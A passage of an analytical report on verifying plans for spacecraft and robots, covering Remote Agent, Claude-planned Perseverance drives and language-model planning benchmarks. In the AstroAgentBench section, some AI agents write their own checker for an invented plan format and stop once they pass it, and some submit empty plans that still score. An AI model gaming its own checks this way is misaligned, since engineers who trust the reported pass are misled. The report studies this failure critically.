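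The high-fidelity simulation revealed a more serious problem in converting the path into commands. *Waypoint Following Dynamics of a Quaternion Error Feedback Attitude Control System* (Karpenko, Halverson and Besser, 2020) describes a simulated fast slew that took 708 seconds, compared with 1,112 for the standard version. To follow it exactly, the orbiter needed a new target orientation five times a second. This required more than 3,500 commands, which could fill nearly half the command memory of a typical spacecraft. An obvious way to reduce the number was to send a target every ten seconds, which took only about 70 commands.

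With targets ten seconds apart, the spacecraft sped up towards each one and slowed down while it waited for the next. A plot of its orientation looked fine, but its rotation rate peaked at 0.268 degrees per second, about twice the limit. On the real orbiter, this could have triggered the safety monitors and put the spacecraft into safe mode, stopping its normal work. The optimiser's path hadn't changed and would still have passed any optimality test. Targets one second apart kept the peak to 0.132 degrees per second but took up a lot of memory. The engineers solved this by sending 50 coefficients from which a small onboard program could reconstruct the whole path.

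NASA's *Fast Attitude Maneuvers for the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter* says the method leaves the attitude control logic unmodified, whereas *Teaching an Old Spacecraft New Tricks to Continue Exploring the Moon*, also from NASA, reports that the full version required changes to the flight software. These accounts can both be true if the new program only supplies targets to the old controller. Until the update was ready, Karpenko used FastMan's results to hand-design simplified "taxicab" slews that needed no new software.

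The first full FastMan slew took place in late July 2020 and was 25 per cent faster than a taxicab slew would have been. NASA credits the project with nearly 200 slews that would otherwise have been impossible, though Karpenko attributed most of the improvement up to then to the taxicab version. That record is encouraging, but a person shaped many of those slews, and NASA's account includes no comparison of predicted and measured rotation rates.

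### Momentum slews and a simulation that drifts

The same orbiter also turns to save fuel. Its reaction wheels build up momentum as gravity and sunlight push on the spacecraft, and it has to fire thrusters to unload them. *Control of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Reaction Wheel Angular Momentum* (Deboeck, Halverson and Tedla) describes how well-timed turns can make the same forces reduce the momentum instead.

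An early analysis used formulas to predict the effect of such slews. The changes in momentum in the flight data were "appreciably larger" than predicted, though Deboeck and colleagues don't say by how much. This discrepancy meant that the formulas couldn't be trusted for planning, and it led to more flight tests and eventually to the high-fidelity simulation. After a first test in 2016, the team flew individual slews in 2022 and 2023 to check the simulation's predictions.

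Planners now simulate about 18,000 possible slews, which takes about 30 hours, and use the results to estimate the effects of about 4.5 million others. They find each simulated slew's effect by simulating the orbiter with and without it and taking the difference. They then discard slews that would blind the star trackers, overheat the spacecraft, drain its battery or interrupt scientific work, and choose a set that brings the momentum close to a target. Before submitting the set, they simulate it as a whole and check the limits again. The mission operations team then independently checks for conflicts, blocked star trackers, and temperature and power problems. If it finds a problem, the planners have to change or cancel the slew.

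The simulation's predicted momentum diverges from the spacecraft's telemetry at a roughly constant rate. The planners calculate a correction from periods without slews, and they leave Sundays free of momentum slews to make sure they have such a period. Even so, better forecasting could have avoided two of the four momentum unloads during one difficult period in January 2024.

Between May 2023 and April 2024, the orbiter made 840 momentum slews and unloaded its wheels nine times, using 0.62 kilograms of fuel. In a comparable period from July 2021, it unloaded them 23 times and used 1.67 kilograms. A poor forecast of momentum mostly wastes fuel, whereas a missed limit on temperature or power could damage the orbiter, so it makes sense that the operations team repeats the checks on those limits.

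### What the checks shared with the generators

| Manoeuvre | Who checked it | What generator and checker shared | What was separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station turns | Not stated for the simulation; thermal and power specialists evaluated the path | Apparently the mass properties and assumed joint movements | A more detailed simulation |
| TRACE slews | Naval Postgraduate School and Goddard | The school worked on both the optimiser's model and its own simulation; Goddard's model is not described | Goddard's staff |
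| Orbiter's fast slews | Not stated | Rate and pointing limits; possibly spacecraft data | Goddard's mission tools and flight-computer test bench |
| Orbiter's momentum slews | Planners, then the operations team | The same simulation for choosing slews and for the final momentum forecast | The operations team's check of the limits |

The planning and checking programs have to share some inputs. A spacecraft has only one set of mass properties, and a checker with a different figure would be less accurate unless someone had measured it better. The shared figure should therefore be tested against something outside both programs. For the station, the engineers varied some inputs to see how much error the path could tolerate, but the published trials didn't include the radiator joints. For the momentum slews, the planners compare the simulation with telemetry every week, which can reveal an error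 that rerunning the same program would repeat.

The flight records can't provide a miss rate for the acceptance formula, because they don't include how many paths the checks rejected or how many candidates were bad. Most of the records also come from people who developed the manoeuvres. The most useful measurement is the station's peak momentum, for which there are published figures from the optimiser, the simulation and the flight. If the team had allowed the simulated peak to reach 95 per cent, the same error of six percentage points would have saturated the gyroscopes.

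## Flight records of AI planners

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan part of the work of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent made its plans on board, and the probe carried them out without waiting for approval from the ground. By contrast, the engineers who turned the space station had about a month to check each path before a flight.

### How Remote Agent planned

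*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a system with three parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, identified faults and suggested repairs.

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but Remote Agent needed only goals, such as spending an hour a day working out the probe's position or running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids, so the planner added a task for taking the pictures. The planner's model required the camera to point at the asteroid throughout, so it also added a turn if the probe was facing elsewhere. Thrusting required 2,416 watts and a constant direction, with the engine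 on standby immediately before and after. The planner kept adding tasks until the plan met every requirement, and it backtracked when a choice led to a dead end. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

If a device failed and the suggested repairs didn't work, the executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the probe on standby and requested a new plan that took account of the failure. NASA also made it possible to switch Remote Agent off with a single command, either from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection.

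### What the tests found before flight

Nobody could test every plan that Remote Agent might make. The developers ran 269 tests of the planner on workstations and more than 300 tests on simple simulators, and repeated both sets for six versions of the software. They ran only two tests on the project's main testbed, which contained spare flight hardware and could not run faster than real time. Engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems reviewed the commands from the expected scenarios, and the team checked those commands automatically against the flight rules.

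In two years the team filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner and 100 about the executive. About 45 per cent of the planner reports concerned its model of the spacecraft, and less than 10 per cent concerned the program that searched for plans. The testers had concentrated on the models because they expected code that had worked unchanged for years to be reliable.

The most serious problems found late were the planner's failures to find a plan in the time allowed. The tests were based on spacecraft turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. NASA had also shortened the experiment from six days to two, which removed most of the slack between tasks. The planner might have to restart at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days, far too many to test. The team instead identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near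 or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

A separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive in 1997 with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker explores every order in which a program's parallel tasks can take their steps, whereas a test tries only the order that happens to occur. The full program had too many possible states, so the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about another week. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the checking revealed five errors, four of which arose from unexpected timing between tasks. The programmers thought they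 would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

One of the errors was in a task that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The task checked whether anything had changed since its previous check, and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep. The group recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

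### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Its first plan was correct, but the planner backtracked much more than an identical planner had in a ground rehearsal the day before. The team later found that the two had different files of asteroid targets, so the rehearsal had covered a slightly different problem than the flight.

At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The probe was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan because two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. A signal had arrived between a task's check and its sleep, the same error that SPIN had found two years earlier in a different part of the executive.

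The programmers had written the faulty part after the 1997 analysis ended, and the Ames group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Havelund and colleagues report that the error never appeared in more than 300 hours of ground system tests. The error depended on very precise timing, which the testers did not control. They note that Remote Agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

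Checking the plan could not have prevented this. A plan validator of the kind used in planning competitions would have replayed the schedule, found the engine shutdown in the right place and accepted the plan. The schedule contains no information about how the executive's tasks signal to one another, so the same plan could succeed on one run and stop halfway on the next. The executive therefore remains part of the trusted base even if an engineer checks every plan. Verifying it thoroughly is more worthwhile than verifying any single plan, because it runs all of them. Bernard and colleagues similarly recommended formal methods for the parts of Remote Agent that stay the same from one mission to the next, since several missions could share the cost.

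After the failure, the Ames group tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had already located it. On the Friday, some of the group read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines without being told where the suspected error was, and by Sunday morning they had found the deadlock using a tool called Java PathFinder. The exercise is good evidence that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error before the flight, because they knew roughly which communication had failed and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

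The Deep Space 1 team wrote a correction within a day or so, but the project decided not to send it because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Remote Agent ran again on 21 May for six hours with the faulty code. This time a sensor message went missing between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of the ion engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm, and the team never found out why the message disappeared.

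Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment met 100 per cent of its objectives. Most of these required it to demonstrate a capability, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a simulated failure, so it could meet them all despite two software faults in about 30 hours of operation.

### Claude's routes for Perseverance

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes planned with Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also interpret images. Human drivers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally choose the waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, and usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly, so the drivers learn of a mistake in the route only afterwards.

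The table compares two accounts that emphasise different things, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

| | JPL | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude received | High-resolution orbital images and data on slopes, described as the same material that human planners use | Overhead images, with data and experience from years of driving, but not the ground-level images |
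| What Claude produced | A continuous path with waypoints, after identifying features such as boulder fields and sand ripples | Ten-metre segments joined into a path, which Claude criticised and revised, and commands in Rover Markup Language |
| Purpose of the simulation | To make sure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software | To check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards |
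| Size of the simulation | Over 500,000 telemetry variables | Over 500,000 variables |
| Human contribution | A route created "without the input of human route planners" | Minor changes by engineers after they reviewed the plans |
| Result | Drives of 210 and 246 metres | A path of about 400 metres, which the rover completed |
| Time saved | No figure | About half the planning time, as an estimate by the engineers |

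The accounts of what humans contributed agree if JPL means that Claude drafted the route alone and the drivers then edited it. The accounts of what data Claude had are harder to reconcile. The drivers made at least one change because of ground-level images that Claude had not seen, so Claude can't have had everything that human planners use. Anthropic's claim that only minor changes were necessary calls for caution because Anthropic sells Claude. The company's description of the edit is more credible because it acknowledges something the model missed.

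No technical paper seems to settle these points. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and NASA Ames, addresses a related problem and cites only JPL's news release for the drives. In the system it describes, a conventional planner chooses the route and the language model explains it to scientists, so an error by the model could mislead a reviewer but would not change the path.

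### What the simulation could catch, and the sand ripples

Rover Markup Language is a format JPL first developed for earlier Mars rovers. The team ran Claude's commands through what JPL calls a "digital twin", the simulation the team uses every day for Perseverance. Judging by the two accounts, the simulation could catch a command that the flight software would not handle properly, a waypoint in the wrong place, or a path that crossed a hazard in the simulated terrain.

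The simulation could not catch a hazard that was missing from its terrain. Neither account explains where that terrain came from. If it came from the same orbital images that Claude used, both the simulation and Claude would have missed a ripple too faint to see from orbit. The figure of 500,000 variables doesn't show which hazards the simulation tested for, because it counts only the quantities tracked. If the simulated ground is firm where the real ground is soft, the simulated values for the rover's position, wheel speeds and power use can all look normal but be wrong.

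The drivers also had images from the rover's cameras, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor along the route more clearly than the orbital images did. Anthropic says the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had. Their check was therefore independent in a way that a check by a second program using the orbital images would not have been.

This care is justified because even a person with good images can misjudge how sand will behave. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) describes a milder case, in which the rover Curiosity entered a field of ripples named Hidden Valley. Its wheels slipped much more than they had on other ripples, and it took a few Martian days to get back to the entrance. The drivers had experience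 with ripples but had not expected this, and afterwards they decided to avoid large ripple fields.

Perseverance had a further safeguard in AutoNav, the onboard navigation that steers it around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* illustrates this with data from the second drive. As the rover moved, it built a height map of the ground ahead, and its software continually compared several possible paths. If the waypoint route had passed too close to a boulder, AutoNav could have steered the rover around it.

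AutoNav offers much less protection against sand. Rovers can identify only geometric hazards by themselves, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*, and a smooth patch of loose sand may have a safe shape. The drivers' review was therefore probably the most important safeguard against the ripples beside the corridor. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model meant to fill this gap by rating the hazard of each pixel in a rover's camera image. Researchers tried it on a test vehicle with the same mobility base as Perseverance. In examples from Mars, it rated flat bedrock as safe and flagged sand ripples and a dune where the slip reached 0.3, meaning that the wheels lost about 30 per cent of the expected movement. If such a model proves reliable, it could check a language model's route against evidence that isn't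 visible from orbit.

### What two successful drives can show

Both drives succeeded, but two successes reveal very little about how often such drives would fail. Suppose that each drive has the same chance of failure, q, and that one drive doesn't affect the other. The chance of two successes is then (1 − q)². Statisticians often treat a failure rate as compatible with the evidence if it would produce a result this good at least 5 per cent of the time. The highest such rate satisfies:

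**(1 − q)² = 0.05**

This gives a q of about 0.78, so two drives without a failure can't rule out a method that fails on three drives out of four. Nobody who knows the rover would expect a failure rate that high, but that confidence comes almost entirely from knowledge of the simulation, the drivers and AutoNav rather than from the two drives. With no failures, it would take 29 drives to bring the limit below 10 per cent and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

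Counting ten-metre segments instead of whole drives doesn't lower the upper limit on the chance of failure per drive. The 456 metres contain about 46 such segments, and 46 successes reduce the limit to about 6 per cent per segment. But an average drive had 23 segments, each of which could fail, so the limit for a whole drive is still 78 per cent. Neighbouring segments also lie on similar ground and depend on the same images, so they are weaker evidence than 46 separate trials.

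The drives also tested the whole process, not just Claude, because the drivers had corrected the plans and AutoNav could depart from them. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* marks the AI-planned route and the actual route of 10 December in different colours on an orbital image. A gap between the two lines could result from the drivers' corrections, AutoNav or ordinary driving error, so the image alone can't measure the quality of Claude's route.

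A more useful record would include every route Claude proposed, the changes the drivers made, and how serious each fault would have been. That would help to estimate the share of bad candidates, which can't be worked out from the drives because only the corrected plans reached Mars. JPL could collect these figures without risking the rover by having Claude plan drives that people had already planned and comparing the plans. The comparison would also test the estimate that Claude halves planning time, if JPL counted the time spent on review and corrections.

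### Learned starting guesses on Astrobee

Engineers can also use a learned model whose output never reaches the vehicle directly. Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide, flies inside the International Space Station by blowing out cabin air. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports a test on Astrobee on 13 February 2025 in which a neural network supplied starting guesses to a conventional optimiser.

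The optimiser, GuSTO, looks for a path that uses little control effort, stays within the robot's speed and thrust limits, and keeps a minimum distance from obstacles. Like other numerical optimisers, it improves a trial path in steps:

1. It replaces the difficult equations with simpler ones that are accurate close to the trial path.
2. It solves the simpler problem, with a limit on how far the new path may move from the old one.
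3. It checks how well the simpler equations matched the real ones, and rejects the new path if the match was poor.
4. If the path still breaks a constraint, it increases the penalty for doing so and tries again. It reports failure if the penalty exceeds a set maximum.

GuSTO normally begins with a straight line between the start and the goal (a "cold start"). The researchers had it solve about 13,000 practice problems in simulation, then trained the network to predict its solutions from the start, the goal and the position of an obstacle. On the station, the network's prediction replaced the straight line (a "warm start"). The robot flew 18 trajectories, and the researchers compared warm and cold starts on the same tasks.

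| Type of task | Average steps, cold start | Average steps, warm start | Time, cold and warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 2,096 | 2,357 | 8.3 s and 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 634 | 254 | 2.6 s and 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 14.3 s and 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 11.2 s and 12.7 s |

The network saved about 60 per cent of the steps on tasks with rotation and 50 per cent with familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles it saved none, and GuSTO had to repair most of its guesses, some of which went straight through the obstacle. The repairs took about 1.5 seconds on average. If the robot had flown the network's guesses directly, these errors could have caused collisions, although the obstacles in this test existed only in software.

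GuSTO corrects a plan, whereas a validator can only accept or reject it. A bad guess from the network therefore does little harm, and engineers can trust the final path without knowing how often the network is wrong. But they still have to trust GuSTO and its model of the robot and the obstacles, because GuSTO produces that path and enforces the constraints.

Banerjee and colleagues say that both starts led to the same final path in all cases, but their averages don't quite support this. Control effort after a warm start was about 32 per cent lower with familiar obstacles and about 12 per cent higher with unfamiliar ones. The most likely explanation is that GuSTO, like the optimiser for the station's turns, can reach different solutions from different starting points. The network can therefore influence which path the robot takes, even though GuSTO enforces the same limits on every path.

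The load on Astrobee's processor varied, which changed how many steps GuSTO could finish before the flight software needed a result. The researchers therefore had to adjust the number of steps and the required accuracy. On a robot with a strict deadline, a poor guess could leave the optimiser without a valid path, and the robot would need a safe action to take instead, such as stopping. The researchers suggest detecting unfamiliar situations and going back to a cold start.

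Some problems on the station came from errors in the robot's position estimate rather than from planning. Astrobee finds its position by recognising visual features on the walls, and in areas with few features its position estimate drifted even when GuSTO had produced a good path. The team moved the tests to areas with more features and kept rotation to a minimum. It also programmed the robot to abort if it lost its position, with operators on the ground ready to take over.

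## Controlled experiments on AI-generated plans

Flight records rarely include rejected plans, but researchers can count them in experiments. They write a planning problem in a formal language, usually PDDL, ask a model for a plan, and have a validator such as VAL replay it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, gives no partial credit, so a plan with 30 correct steps and one impossible step counts as a failure.

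### PlanBench and the early results

Much of the early work came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that most claims about language models' planning rested on everyday tasks, where a model might recall a familiar answer. PlanBench used problems like those in planning competitions, and the models of the time did poorly on them.

Its best-known problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. The PlanBench versions have at most five blocks, and the shortest solutions take at most 16 steps. In Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers replaced the names of actions and properties with unrelated or misleading words. The logic is unchanged, so the two versions are equally hard for a conventional planner. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny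 and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researchers' figures for GPT-4, which solved 40 per cent of the ordinary problems but only 4 per cent of the disguised ones. GPT-4's score would not have fallen so far if it had reasoned only from the stated rules.

PlanBench is now too easy to show differences between the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without an added planning system, averaged about 97 per cent on four PlanBench problem sets, including disguised ones.

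### Harder problems for newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, and plans could exceed 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes. VAL checked every plan from the language models.

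| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the general claim that language models can't plan. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the disguised domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But its score fell by seven problems in those four domains and by seven in the four it never identified. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success.

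Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the same few actions recur. In Rovers, the domain closest to mission work, planetary rovers collect samples, take pictures and send data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of these problems, while LAMA solved 34.

The systems also fail differently. A conventional planner is designed to return a valid plan or none, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 ordinary problems unsolved, so an engineer would still have to validate every plan it produced. The language models would also cost far more to run. Corrêa and colleagues note that they need large clusters, while the conventional planners often finish within seconds on one processor core.

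### Acting step by step, and impossible tasks

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 problems described in ordinary English, with the PDDL version kept hidden for checking. It compared six ways of prompting the models and three designs for agents that act in a simulated environment, in 1,800 runs. The best combination solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems when the model wrote a complete plan in advance. The best result was 40 per cent when agents acted step by step and the first impossible action ended the run.

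Acting should have been no harder than planning, because an agent could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. Instead, the agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. Such errors can come late in a plan; in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking completed about 20 actions on average before it broke a constraint. A spacecraft would already have carried out those actions, which is a good reason to validate the whole plan before sending the first command.

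Ten of the 50 problems had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27 per cent of impossible Blocksworld problems as unsolvable. Stronger models may do better, since those in the 2026 study included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, older model. Until tests show that they do, engineers have good reason to limit a model's attempts.

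### LLM-Modulo

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati's group proposed that language models could still help with planning by suggesting plans for external programs, called critics, to judge. One critic might check preconditions and another a budget. If any critic finds an error, a controller puts the rejected plan and the critics' comments into a new prompt. According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the loop continues until the critics accept a plan or a set number of rounds runs out. No human takes part in this loop, so any guarantee about the final plan comes from the critics.

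*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the design to travel plans and used the benchmark's scoring rules as critics. This is a sensible way to satisfy known rules, but the score can't reveal requirements that the rules omit.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much a validator's feedback helps. They let Gemini 1.5 Pro revise its plans up to ten times, with feedback from either a validator or the model itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

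| Problem set | First plan | Model's own critique | Validator's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Harder deliveries | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Robot moving through rooms | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Harder rooms | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |

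Bohnet and colleagues plotted each round of self-critique for the Blocksworld, delivery and room problems, and much of the gain came in the first revision. Feedback had limits on the harder sets. Even with a validator rejecting every bad plan, the model solved only 37 per cent of the disguised problems, because it failed to find a good plan for the rest within ten attempts.

Some of the gain comes from having more attempts. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model could do well without any critique if it made many guesses and a sound verifier picked a correct one. This approach is safe only if the verifier accepts no bad plans.

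### Models that check their own plans

In the first experiments on self-critique, language models often failed to catch invalid plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), one language model wrote plans for 100 problems and another judged them, for up to 15 rounds. The judge accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84 per cent) and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones.

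The 84 per cent probably overstates how often the judge missed a bad plan. Each run ended as soon as the judge accepted a plan, so the count leaves out bad plans it had already rejected. The share of accepted plans that were bad is more useful to an engineer. Of the 92 plans the judge accepted, 38 (41 per cent) were invalid. The 2024 work on self-verification found that errors in judging, writing criticism and using it could add up, and often left the model with a worse answer than its first guess.

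The newer results in the table are much better. With five critiques of each plan and a majority vote, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 89.3 per cent of the small Blocksworld problems, up from 49.8 per cent. These figures put a rough upper limit on the miss rate. About 50 per cent of first plans were bad, and the model must have replaced a bad first plan with a good one in at least 39.5 per cent of all problems. It replaced a plan only if it rejected it, so it missed at most about 21 per cent of the bad first plans. For the larger Blocksworld problems, with one critique per plan, the same calculation shows only that the model missed at most about 48 per cent. False acceptance remained the most common error, and false rejection was rare.

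The prompt made a large difference. Bohnet and colleagues told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state, which is essentially what a validator does. When they removed these instructions and the domain definition from the prompt, ten rounds of critique raised the success rate on Blocksworld only from 56.1 to 57.5 per cent.

Newer models have therefore weakened the early result without reversing it. The models in this experiment date from October 2024, before most of today's reasoning models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable false-acceptance rate for the strongest models of 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that neither a critic nor a memory of past mistakes improved their agents. Where a PDDL model exists, VAL checks plans more reliably than self-critique, with very little computation. Self-critique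 is most tempting where there is no validator, but it's also hardest to measure how often the model accepts bad plans in those cases.

### Plans for satellites and spacecraft

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 35 space planning problems, such as scheduling satellite images or adding relay satellites to a network. The agents had two hours per problem and wrote their own planning programs. A separate program then recalculated the orbits, lines of sight, turning times and battery use where the task required them. It accepted 153 of the 175 submissions. The agents using GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 passed all 35 problems, and the one using MiniMax M2.7 passed 23.

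Many failures began when an agent misread the task. Some agents invented a format for the plan, wrote a checker for that format, and stopped when their plan passed. Others trusted their own simulator even after its results differed from those of the official one. The successful agents more often used such differences to find their mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an orbit calculation that put a satellite about 17.6 kilometres from where the official program did. After the official program rejected a camera angle of 30.041 degrees for exceeding the 30-degree limit, Claude corrected its calculation and produced a valid plan.

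That correction is useful only if the official checker is right. An agent that adjusts its orbit model until it matches the checker's will also copy any error in the checker's model, and a bad plan will then pass both. Engineers would need to compare the checker with real tracking data to find such errors.

Acceptance also didn't guarantee a useful plan. Sixteen of the 153 accepted plans scored zero. Another five, all for photographing regions of the Earth, were empty because the agent had invented actions that the official program did not recognise. These five still scored about 21 out of 100 because an idle satellite saves battery power. In total, about 14 per cent of the accepted plans achieved nothing.

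A more subtle failure involved stereo imaging, which needs two pictures of the same ground from different angles. The instructions did not make clear which side of the satellite's track counted as positive. Kimi K2.6 used the opposite convention from the official program, so its pictures met the limits on pointing and timing but mostly failed to overlap. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign in two of its plans, coverage of the targets rose from under 2 per cent to 89 and 97 per cent. A person could have misread the instructions too, so the specification is partly at fault.

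*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower job, in which one spacecraft approaches and inspects another. An operator might ask the inspecting spacecraft to approach slowly, circle the target for two orbits and withdraw to 50 metres. A language model turns the request into a partial specification, leaving blank whatever the operator didn't mention. Conventional planning software fills in the blanks, and an optimiser calculates a path that would keep the spacecraft out of a zone around the target even if it lost control and drifted for one orbit.

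The researchers wrote the intended specification for each of 300 commands before generating its wording, so every command had a known correct answer. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered the full specification for 98 per cent of the commands. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did so for 75 per cent of the 100 commands used to develop the prompts. A checker looked for unsupported manoeuvres and contradictions and returned any errors to Qwen for revision. Two rounds of revision raised its score to 88 per cent, and allowing up to five brought no further gain. Most of the remaining incorrect specifications were well formed but meant something the operator had not asked for, so the checker did not detect the errors.

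The optimiser could not catch these errors either. Takubo and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that used fixed language rules, and gave it commands in an unfamiliar, clipped radio style. This system produced a finished path for 85 per cent of the commands, but the path matched the request for only 60 per cent. For a quarter of the commands, the spacecraft would have had a path that met the modelled safety limits but was for the wrong manoeuvre. Showing the operator the specification in plain words before the optimiser runs would take little effort and catch some of these errors.

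### When nobody supplies the world model

In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the language model received the same PDDL files that VAL used, so both had the same description of what each action required and achieved. Those files were correct by definition. For a real mission, engineers must write the files themselves, and they may misstate how much energy a transmission uses. If they write a good model, a conventional planner can often use it with less computation than a language model needs. Language models are most attractive when engineers have only a description in English, but then a validator has no formal model to check the plan against.

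A language model could also write the formal model, but the results vary widely. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) tested this in chemistry, where a plan lists the reactions that lead to a desired molecule. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every problem when the researchers split the work into stages, but none when they had to turn the chemical notation directly into PDDL. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed even with stages, because small errors in its otherwise accurate pieces made the final plan impossible to execute.

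Translation errors are more dangerous when they cause a plan to be accepted. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), language models translated plans into a form that a model checker could examine. The verdict was right for about 96 per cent of plans with GPT-5 and about 52 per cent with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, so the check had not verified the plan that would run.

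*As You Wish* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for farm robots. One language model writes the mission and another turns the farmer's request into a logical formula. SPIN, the model checker that found errors in Remote Agent, then checks the mission against the formula and returns any violation for another attempt. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the formula matches the request. Their design lets either a person or a language model approve the formula. A domain expert is the better choice, since two language models can misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

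Even a correct translation omits facts that nobody has measured. The lunar orbiter's planners compare their simulation with telemetry every week because it drifts away from the real spacecraft. In a benchmark, the model always matches the world, so the success rates in these experiments are little help in estimating how often an accepted plan would fail in flight because the model was wrong.

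## Controlled experiments on AI-written code

Researchers can start checking a program by compiling and running it, whereas checking a plan requires a model of the world. Experiments have checked AI-written code using coding rules, tests and machine-checked proofs. The stronger checks rule out more errors but require a more exact statement of what the program must do.

### Coding rules

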